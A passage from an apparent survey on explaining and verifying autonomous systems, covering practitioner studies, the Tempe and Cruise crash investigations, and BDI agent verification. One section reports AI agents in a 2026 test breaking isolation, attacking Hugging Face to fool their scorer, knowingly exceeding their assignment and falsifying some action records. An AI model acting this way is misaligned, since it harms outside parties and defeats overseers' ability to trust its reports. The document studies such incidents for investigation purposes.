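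The eight participants, all from one company, had trouble at every stage. They did not agree on what an explanation was, and their ideas differed with their backgrounds and jobs. During brainstorming, they drifted towards familiar and more measurable topics, such as performance and safety. When they wrote the requirements down, they were unsure how to test them. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anybody. Habiba and colleagues call these results preliminary, and eight people at one company cannot represent the industry. Still, observing people at work is probably a more reliable way to identify their difficulties than asking them to remember those difficulties in an interview.

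Explanations for engineers may be easier to test than explanations for drivers. A tester cannot measure whether a system meets the requirement "The system shall explain why it braked." A better requirement would be that the log names the sensor reading that triggered the braking, and that the same software does not brake when someone replays the run without that reading. A tester can check both parts, but finding out whether drivers understand the log would take a trial with drivers.

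*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews at several companies about how people test autonomous driving systems, what acceptance criteria they use for each activity, and which challenge is most critical. The analysis groups the practices participants described by their role in planning evidence, producing and evaluating it, and deciding when testing is sufficient. In the studies of machine-learning practitioners, people mostly talked about models and their features. Someone who approves a driverless car for the road must also decide whether the evidence covers enough of the situations the car might meet, and explaining any single decision does little to help with that.

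### Robots and nuclear sites

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-day workshop in June 2024. Most of the 30 participants were researchers in formal methods or agent programming, so the report collects expert opinion and is not a survey of engineers. The participants had 11 case studies to work from, including a drone that inspects mines, a robot that inspects a nuclear facility and an underwater vehicle that follows pipes.

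They wanted to be able to trace each action or decision back to the component, function or process that produced it, both to diagnose faults and to improve the system. This can be difficult. In one of their examples, a vision system identifies a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus, and the driving software infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. Feature attribution would highlight the pixels that led to the label "person", and that label is correct. The fault may lie in the component that turned the label into a pedestrian, or in a requirement whose writers didn't consider pictures on buses. Feature attribution only scores the classifier's inputs, so it can't help an engineer determine which.

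Farrell and colleagues also want explanations of the engineering process, so that a regulator can see whether the developers tested enough and simplified their models appropriately. Such simplifications mattered in one case study, where engineers wrote 20 requirements for an existing robotic system that grasps space debris and tested the system in simulation and on physical hardware. Runtime monitors detected the faults the engineers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

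If a system moves to a new environment or gets new software, earlier verification results may no longer apply. Farrell and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems so that engineers can redo only part of the verification after such a change.

Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022), in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, interviewed 16 stakeholders in the nuclear sector. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented scenarios, asked what information the stakeholders would want, and compared the findings with the way people explain things. Data scientists who are asked about models and tools tend to answer in those terms, but people given a scenario in which a system has done something can say what they would want to know without first deciding which technique would supply it. Luckcuck and colleagues mention a similar method that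 uses short stories to ask about ethical requirements, because people who are asked directly may give the answer they think they ought to give.

Taylor also helped design the waste-store rover, and the design team planned to use the interviews as the basis for its further work on explanation requirements. The team chose the kinds of question in its design (the operator's about C and B, and the inspector's about a waypoint too near a drum) with support from earlier literature. It warns that a particular site may need others.

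The question about C and B is a debugging question, so the data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews would recognise it. The inspector's question has no close counterpart among their needs. The nearest is the financial auditors' check on small changes to an input, which normally covers only the inputs somebody tries. The difference probably comes from the stakes, since a lender can tolerate some bad predictions if the model does well on average, but a nuclear site may not be able to tolerate a single collision with a drum.

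### Seven questions engineers ask

Farrell and colleagues, whose group works largely on formal methods, recommend asking which questions these methods are best suited to answer before assuming they are always the right choice. The following list is a synthesis of the studies above and does not appear in any of them. Some of the questions have better support than others.

1. Why did the system do this instead of what I expected? For the rover, the engineer asks why it turned towards waypoint C. This question has the most support, because debugging comes up in both large sets of interviews with machine-learning practitioners.
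2. What would have changed the decision? The rover might have carried on to B if the sensor signal had been slightly weaker. The "what if" explanations that one practitioner gives to customers are of this kind.
3. Which component or requirement was at fault? The sensor may have failed, the classifier may have mistaken a shadow for a crate, or the rule for diversions may have been wrong from the start. The support comes mainly from the workshop.
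4. Can the system ever do X? The nuclear inspector wants to know whether any diversion could take the rover too close to a drum. The complaint about corner cases raises the same issue.
5. Under what assumptions does the answer hold, and are they still true? A proof about the rover's route may rely on a map that was correct last month. Data scientists who worry about drift are asking a version of this question.
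6. Does the fix work without breaking something else? If an engineer makes the classifier less sensitive so that shadows no longer divert the rover, it might also miss a real crate. None of the interview studies reports this question directly. It follows from the need to debug, together with the workshop's concern about verification after a change.
7. Have we checked enough? Somebody has to decide when the rover is ready to enter the store. The support comes from the interviews on testing driverless cars and from the workshop.

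Questions 1 to 3 concern one decision, or one run that contains it. Questions 4 to 7 concern all of the system's possible behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen, though parts of them concern only one moment or one run. For example, a runtime monitor can check whether an assumption holds at this moment, and replaying the failed run shows whether the fix works in that case.

Feature attribution addresses only the first kind of question, and only in part. It can help explain why the classifier reported an obstacle. It is less useful for finding out what would have changed the decision, because a score shows that an input mattered but not how far it would have to change. Bhatt and colleagues make a similar point about gradient-based methods, which describe how a model responds to a tiny input change that may not be possible in the real world. Averaging the scores over thousands of inputs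 gives a broader picture of the model, but only for those inputs.

The interviews may understate how much engineers want answers to questions 4 to 7. When asked about explanation tools, people think of the ones they know, which in these studies were mostly SHAP and LIME.

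## Accident investigations: what had to be explained after failures

In interviews, engineers say what they would want to know if something went wrong. After a real failure, investigators have to work with whatever records exist, and regulators, courts and injured people want answers too.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with a changing label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs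 the last seconds from data that Uber supplied.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along that lane | None |
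| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for objects with its label. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were, but it usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it. As a result, while the woman was walking across the car's path, the system switched for about four seconds between predicting that she would stand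 still and predicting that she would travel alongside the car.

Correct classification might not have been enough either. The system never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking during which the system could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the design allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision, and by then it would not. The operator had looked back at the road about a second before impact, and she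 began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The wrong predictions were probably a more important fault than the delay, because they had already used up the time in which the car could have stopped. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes would have needed about 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

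The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a fault log alone would not have helped. Investigators needed the labels, predicted paths and plans that the system had recorded. They also compared Uber's data with data from the car's standard Volvo recorders, which covered only 8 to 15 seconds, and found that the two records of the car's motion matched. The dashboard video was less reliable about visibility, since investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than it suggests.

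The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and its statement of probable cause mentions none of this software behaviour. The contributing causes include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its ineffective oversight of operators. To reach those conclusions, investigators needed an inward-facing camera, interviews and company records. The camera showed that the operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the records showed that Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. A regulator deciding whether Uber should test on public roads would need these findings, most of which an engineer repairing the prediction software could ignore.

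Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, and the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

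Could a specification checked beforehand have exposed the fault? The NTSB does not make this claim, but it seems likely for the lost history. The requirement might read:

always ( relabelled → history kept )

Whenever the system changes an object's label, it must keep the object's earlier positions. Uber's system discarded them by design, so a model checker would have found a counterexample almost immediately, in which an object moves steadily towards the car's lane, its label changes, and the system predicts that it will stand still. Thinking of the requirement would have been harder. Uber had reason to consider pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training prepared operators for such pedestrians. Proving that the system would always label them correctly would have been far more difficult.

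### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

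Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

The robotaxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it classified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. As in Tempe, the sensors had picked up useful information that later stages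 of the software did not use.

The experts disagree about the initial impact. Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and attributed the impact to the driver who had launched her into its path, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues instead that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting her, but that its programming could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. Both accounts could be right about the tracking, since following two objects accurately does not require predicting that they will collide. They differ over how much a robotaxi ought to anticipate, which the recorded data cannot settle. (Formal definitions of cause, discussed later, require a similar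 choice about which alternatives to consider.)

*Lessons* also suggests a more cautious rule, that after a crash with a pedestrian the car should wait for remote confirmation before moving. Turning this into a specification goes a step beyond the source, but it shows how much depends on the wording:

always ( contact → ( halting until confirmed ) )

Here, "halting" means that the car is braking or stationary, and "confirmed" means that a remote staff member has checked that it may move. If "contact" means any impact the software registers, the pullover breaks the specification, and a model checker could have found this before the accident. If it means an impact the software has classified as hitting a pedestrian, the pullover satisfies the specification, because the software had recorded a side collision. Fisher and colleagues verify a system's choices against its beliefs, so their approach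 has the same weakness when those beliefs are wrong. A requirement covering every impact, however classified, would be safer but would leave more cars blocking the road after minor bumps.

The regulators' difficulties began with a simpler question, which was what had happened after the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the ground that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of it in several meetings. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reported that Cruise staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems hindered or prevented regulators from seeing it. Saying that the car had moved off with a woman underneath would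 have helped the regulators more than the video did. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

Cruise commissioned both reviews, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. Smith (2024), a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. According to Fortune (2024), the internal investigation also could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. Detailed data from the car could not fill this gap.

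### July 2026: motives in the records of software agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A later investigation found that the agents had a somewhat different goal.

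Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI started the test runs on 7 July. The next day, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack, most on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

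The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed.

The investigators had AI systems label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The AI systems labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When they picked one main motive for each agent, they labeled about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or other attempts. These figures are rough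 because the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. The investigators also note that an agent may have wanted records of other attempts for reasons besides finding a solution.

The written reasoning also revealed a mistaken assumption. The agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. It would have been hard to understand from a log of actions alone why agents with passing answers did so much more work. The assumption explains their behaviour, just as a mistaken obstacle reading would explain the rover's turn towards waypoint C.

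Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One noted this and decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A later section covers whether such reasoning can be trusted to explain why an agent acted.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about what they could not establish:

- They relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. These made mistakes, often accepted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception.
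- About 7% of the transcripts contained records of actions that the agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler changes could have escaped notice.
- They had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and they could not question the model behind most of the attack.
- They did not learn why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. How the behaviour had arisen in training was outside their remit.

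OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI published its own account the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this account covered events before and after the period the outside investigators examined. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for NTSB-style access and editorial independence. The comparison is reasonable, although the NTSB also depended on data and playback from Uber.

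OpenAI's engineers needed to know what the agents were trying to do because the remedy depends on it. If the agents had only been looking for solutions, hiding the solutions better might have been enough. When agents also try to fool the scorer, it is important to remove impossible tasks and protect the scoring process too.

A specification requiring that no information pass from one agent's run to another's might have exposed the opportunity, although it could not have predicted the motive. This is an inference, not a finding of the investigation. A model checker could have tested the requirement against a model of the test environment, if that model included the shared services the agents used. A runtime monitor could also have checked for messages between runs during the test.

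### A flight recorder for robots

Roboticists have proposed an "ethical black box", a recorder that would continuously store what a robot senses, what it does and, where possible, the reasons for its decisions. Investigators could consult it after an accident, as they do an aircraft's flight recorder. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, mention a similar proposal for driverless cars. They also quote the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which recommended that decision-making systems store key data from before, during and after an accident, and that investigators be able to interrogate these systems after an incident. They found no fuller requirements in the Law Commission consultation paper containing this recommendation. The recording rules described earlier supply some of those requirements.

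The Tempe crash is a good argument for such a recorder, because the explanation depended on labels and predictions that the system had stored several times a second. Investigators could not have worked these out from the car's movements.

The other cases suggest two additions to the basic design. The Cruise investigation lacked a clear account of what remote staff saw, so a recorder should also store whatever appears on the operator's screen. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records, so the recorder should be somewhere the system it monitors can't change it. Even a complete record would cover only what one system did, so engineers also need the software and its design documents to find out whether other systems have the same fault.

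### How common is the fault?

An accident report can explain in detail how one failure happened, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures occur. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. These figures do not show how often the system discarded a pedestrian's history without anyone getting hurt. To find out, engineers would have to search the logs of ordinary journeys for label changes followed by wrong predictions.

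Investigators also choose cases because the consequences were serious, so near misses rarely get the same attention. METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Before the Hugging Face report, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but a count of incidents depends on what companies notice and disclose. Model checking can show that a fault is possible before it has caused an accident, but not how often it occurs, since a counterexample might describe something that happens every day or once in a decade.

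### Explanations for courts and the public

*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, examines what lawyers need in civil claims for harm caused by autonomous systems. A claimant who sues the producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect might be a failed sensor, or a system that its developers had not adequately designed or trained for the place where it operated. The court may also need the failure rate of the whole fleet to judge how often and in what situations the system malfunctions.

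In a claim against the user, by contrast, the claimant usually has to prove that the user breached a duty of care, so the court needs to know what the user could reasonably rely on and whether they could override the system. Buiten and colleagues therefore discuss "second-order explanations", which describe what information the user received before and during operation. In a case like Tempe, an engineer would see the lack of an alert when the braking delay began as a design choice, while a court would also see it as evidence about what the operator could have known.

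Some of the detail that engineers want may be unnecessary in court. If a company never tested its car with pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, a judge might hold it responsible without learning exactly how the software lost track of one. Buiten and colleagues also argue that producers should not escape liability by pleading that AI is unpredictable, and that they should have to explain what they did to reduce the unpredictability.

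US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil actions for damages, so a claimant has to prove the facts by other means. Omeiza and Kunze mention a proposal by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz to use mathematical models to determine fault in collisions. With an agreed model, experts could check whether a recorded trace broke the model's rules, a task well suited to formal methods. A court would still have to decide matters such as whether the company had trained its operator properly.

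The public usually needs less technical detail than a court, but needs it early and from a source it has reason to trust. In San Francisco, people needed to know that the car had dragged a woman after hitting her, whether other Cruise cars might do the same, and who outside the company had checked. Exponent's second-by-second reconstruction became public in January 2024, almost four months after the accident.

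## Proofs and traces for agents that reason with beliefs and goals

After the Tempe crash, investigators had to use stored labels and predicted paths to work out why the car acted as it did. This is easier with a BDI agent, because it chooses actions using explicit beliefs and goals that engineers can record and read. Engineers can also check, before the system runs, what it would choose under every combination of beliefs it might form.

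### How a BDI agent chooses

BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the agent has stored about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (conditions on the agent's beliefs and goals) and a list of steps. For the waste-store rover, a plan might read:

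blocked(B) : not visited(C), not tooClose(C) ← drop goTo(B), goTo(C)

The event comes before the colon, the guard after it, and the steps after the arrow. When the rover comes to believe that something blocks the way to B, it checks whether it believes that it has already visited C or that C is too close to a drum. If it believes neither, it gives up on B and heads for C.

The agent repeats a cycle in which it perceives its surroundings, adds new beliefs and deletes outdated ones, looks for plans whose event and guard match, selects one and carries out the next step. In Gwendolen, a BDI programming language that researchers use for verification, the agent by default selects the matching plan that the programmer wrote first.

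These reasons are readable because each link between them is explicit. An action belongs to a plan, the agent selected the plan because of an event and a guard, and each belief in the guard came from a sensor, an earlier plan or the programmer. But the reasons can still be hard to follow. Dennis and Oren (2022) point out in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* that real programs nest plans inside other plans, and that understanding the low-level plans may take about as much effort as debugging any other software.

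### Separating decisions from perception and control

A BDI agent is poorly suited to recognising a crate in a camera image or steering a wheel, so engineers usually give it only the high-level decisions. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe an unmanned aircraft whose autopilot uses continuous control to fly to a destination. The agent intervenes only if something goes wrong or the aircraft needs a new destination.

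The simulated Mars rover in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) works in a similar way. A Gwendolen agent chooses the next waypoint, skipping any with high radiation until the level falls. It passes the chosen waypoint to other software, which plans the path and drives the wheels.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose the same division for the waste-store rover and restrict machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images. They add a component called the Explainer, which stores sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plan each event triggered. All of the system's information passes through the agent and the Explainer, or is at least copied to them. If a bumper signal could stop the wheels without reaching either component, the Explainer would have no record of why the rover stopped.

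This division also makes verification feasible. Distances and speeds vary continuously, but the agent mostly receives yes-or-no alerts, such as a warning that radiation has passed a threshold. A model checker can search combinations of these alerts, but it could not try every possible reading.

### Checking every choice

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine to explore every possible execution. Gwendolen runs on Java, so AJPF can check a Gwendolen agent's program directly. Many model checkers instead require engineers to write a separate, simplified model, which might not match the program.

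Engineers first work out which perceptions could reach the agent. They then replace the real world with a small program that delivers or withholds each perception at random. Whenever AJPF reaches a random choice, it explores both outcomes. For the rover, it would explore what happens when the sensor reports an obstacle on the way to B and when it doesn't, then do the same for the next perception. The search therefore includes runs in which the sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there.

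The property that matters most to the nuclear inspector is that the agent never chooses a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum. In logic:

always ( B tooClose(X) → not I goTo(X) )

Here B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". AJPF's property language also has G for goals and A for actions. It cannot express "for every waypoint", so engineers would write one such formula for each waypoint X.

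Engineers need to word this property carefully. Suppose the rover is already on its way to X when somebody updates the map to show a drum there. For at least a moment, the rover has both the new belief and the old intention, so AJPF would report a violation. Engineers could write the property about actions instead, so that the rover never starts a trip to X while it believes X is too close. That version would let a rover that had already set off keep going, so they would also need to require it to drop the trip.

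If AJPF finds no violation, the engineers have proved that no sequence of perceptions in their model leads the program to intend a trip to a waypoint that it believes is too close to a drum. The proof doesn't show that the program's beliefs are true, and it covers only destinations. The rover might pick a safe waypoint and still pass too close to a drum on the way, so the path-planning software needs its own analysis.

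Missing beliefs are another problem. The guard "not tooClose(C)" succeeds whenever the rover has no belief that C is too close, even if nobody has measured the distance. Requiring a positive belief, such as farEnough(C), would be safer, because the rover would then stay away from places it has no beliefs about. AJPF would accept either version, because both satisfy the property as stated.

Despite these limits, the result helps engineers investigate an incident. If a verified rover ends up beside a drum, they can largely rule out a choice the agent believed was dangerous and concentrate on the map, the sensors and the path planner.

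*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this kind of check to a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. A Gwendolen agent makes the robot's decisions, and one of its plans has a guard requiring that the agent does not believe there is dangerous radiation at its current location. The agent has a contract that states what it guarantees to the rest of the system. The paper translates these guarantees into AJPF's property language and checks the agent program against them.

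### A satellite that tries to stay on its path

One case study in *Verifying autonomous systems* is a satellite that must keep to a particular path around the Earth. Ideally, engineers would prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path. That proof would require assuming that nothing can push the satellite off, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified weaker properties.

They began with a simple environment that gives the satellite only its position. They assumed that whenever the agent uses its path-planning software, it eventually believes it has reached the path, and that whenever it then uses its path-maintenance software, it continues to believe it is on the path. Under those assumptions, AJPF verified that, from some time onward, the satellite always believes it is on its path. Control engineers have their own mathematical methods for checking whether the assumptions are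 correct.

Next, they considered a broken fuel line, which can vent fuel and knock the satellite off course. The agent has to fix the thruster, for example by switching valves, and then work out a new path. The property is:

always ( B offPath → eventually I onPath )

Whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it will at some point intend to return. The formula does not guarantee that the satellite will succeed, or that it will notice it has drifted, since noticing depends on its sensors.

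When they allowed for thruster faults that the satellite could not repair, they still verified that it eventually either always believes it is on its path or has informed ground control of a problem.

The failed proofs were at least as informative. While trying to verify that the satellite would always eventually get onto its path under suitable conditions, the researchers found several bugs. In one, the satellite received a message to move to a new position while it was dealing with a fault, and tried to move to two places at once. A tester could easily miss this bug, because each task works on its own and the bug appears only when they overlap. The counterexample from AJPF shows how the two tasks interfere.

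### Answering "why did you do that?" from a trace

AJPF covers runs that have not happened. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, presents a prototype that uses a Gwendolen agent's trace to answer questions about a run that has. While the agent runs, the software records events such as perceiving something, finding that a guard holds, selecting a plan and carrying out an action. Storing the agent's complete state at every step would slow the agent down, so the software records enough information in the events to reconstruct the state later.

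The prototype works backwards through the trace using a few rules. It explains an action by finding the plan that contained it, and the choice of that plan by finding the event that triggered it and the beliefs that satisfied its guard. It traces a belief to its source, which may be a sensor, another plan or the agent's initial program. At each stage, it looks for the most recent matching event from the same intention, since an agent may be working on several intentions at once.

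Applied to the diversion, the rules would give this chain:

1. The rover moved to C because it had selected the diversion plan, which contains that move.
2. It selected the plan because it had just come to believe that something blocked the way to B, and it had no belief that ruled out C.
3. It believed that the way to B was blocked because its perception software had reported an obstacle.

In Luckcuck and colleagues' short answer for the operator, the rover reports an obstacle between A and B and adds that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. The first part comes directly from the trace. The second part is the programmer's reason for writing the plan, and a trace would contain it only if somebody had attached it to the plan as a note or a goal. An engineer who suspects that the plan is wrong would need that reason too.

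The chain stops at the report of an obstacle. If a neural network mistook a shadow for a crate, the trace can show that the network's output caused the diversion but not why the network produced it. Still, the engineer now knows which component and which moment to examine.

To make the answers easier to read, Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary to translate program terms into English, so "state(X)" might become "the robot is in state X". By default, the explanation stops at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and users can click on parts of it for more detail. Operators and engineers can therefore start from the same record and read to the depth each needs.

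There is little evidence that the button works well. Koeman and colleagues tried it on tutorial programs and on a prototype agent that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, accounting for wind and acceptable risk. The agent's developers said the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but the operators did not evaluate them. Koeman and colleagues also describe Whyline, an earlier tool that answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about Java programs. It helped developers debug failures substantially faster, but was unsuitable for runs of more than a few minutes.

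The prototype can't answer "why not?" questions. These are harder because a trace records what the agent did, and an omission might result from a plan the agent never considered.

### Finding where two accounts diverge

People often ask for an explanation because they expected something else. Dennis and Oren therefore compare two accounts of the same run, one from the agent and one from the person. Each account includes the available plans, their priorities, and what the agent perceived and believed at each step.

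The dialogue starts when one participant asks why the agent took an action, or why it didn't. The other names the plan responsible. The questioner can accept this, ask why the agent selected that plan, or name a different plan. They then discuss the beliefs in the plan's guard, and how each belief arose, until they find where their accounts differ. One participant may not know about a plan, they may rank two plans differently, or they may disagree about what the agent perceived.

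In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint, and the person asks why it did not drive on at step 17. The person knows that the rover had reached the waypoint and still had the goal of moving on. But the person thinks the terrain was safe from step 6 onwards, while the rover's trace shows that it perceived the terrain as unsafe at step 15. This difference explains the stop, so the person can check the terrain or the sensor without reading the rest of the trace.

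In another example, a robot inspects barrels at a site such as a nuclear waste store, but a person expects it to inspect the walls. Both plans are applicable. The person thinks wall inspection has priority, but the program gives the two plans equal priority. No sensor has failed, so an engineer who looks only for faulty readings would not find the cause.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends if the program has a finite number of plans and conditions. They also prove that if the participants disagree about which action the agent took, some dialogue will reveal the underlying difference. The number of exchanges is at most proportional to the product of the numbers of plans, conditions in a guard and time steps. This could be far too many for a person, so they add a strategy in which participants ask "why?" only about points on which they disagree.

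These guarantees assume that both participants apply the rules of the language without mistakes. A person who forgets a belief or overlooks a plan they know about could keep the dialogue from working as intended. In the implementation, a second software agent took the person's role, and Dennis and Oren chose their examples from many dialogues because they made intuitive sense. An engineer with a second version of the program might benefit sooner than an operator, since a computer could run both sides and report where the two versions first differ.

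### Desires, beliefs and preferences in a goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows how an agent can achieve a goal. For some goals the agent must complete every step, and for others it chooses one of several options. The actions are at the bottom of the tree. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use such a tree and a trace to collect the reasons for an action.

Their algorithm looks for desires, beliefs and preferences. The desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible and the conditions that ruled out other options. The preferences explain why the agent passed over options that were available. If the agent tried another option and failed, the algorithm also reports that. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the problem.

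In their example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has better coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. A shop sells good coffee at a higher price.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses this example to compare ordinary and contrastive questions. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" includes all six reasons in the table, while the answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" includes only two.

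| Reason | Type | Included in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted coffee from the kitchen | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No |

The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree that leads to both actions, which here is the goal of getting a staff card. The agent had decided on kitchen coffee before it reached that point. The reasons for that decision apply equally to both cards, so the algorithm removes them.

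How many reasons the algorithm can remove depends on the alternative. If the person asked why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the same rules would keep all six reasons, because the choice between kitchen and shop is at the top of the tree. When the person doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm considers every valid one and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. This is cautious but may produce a long answer.

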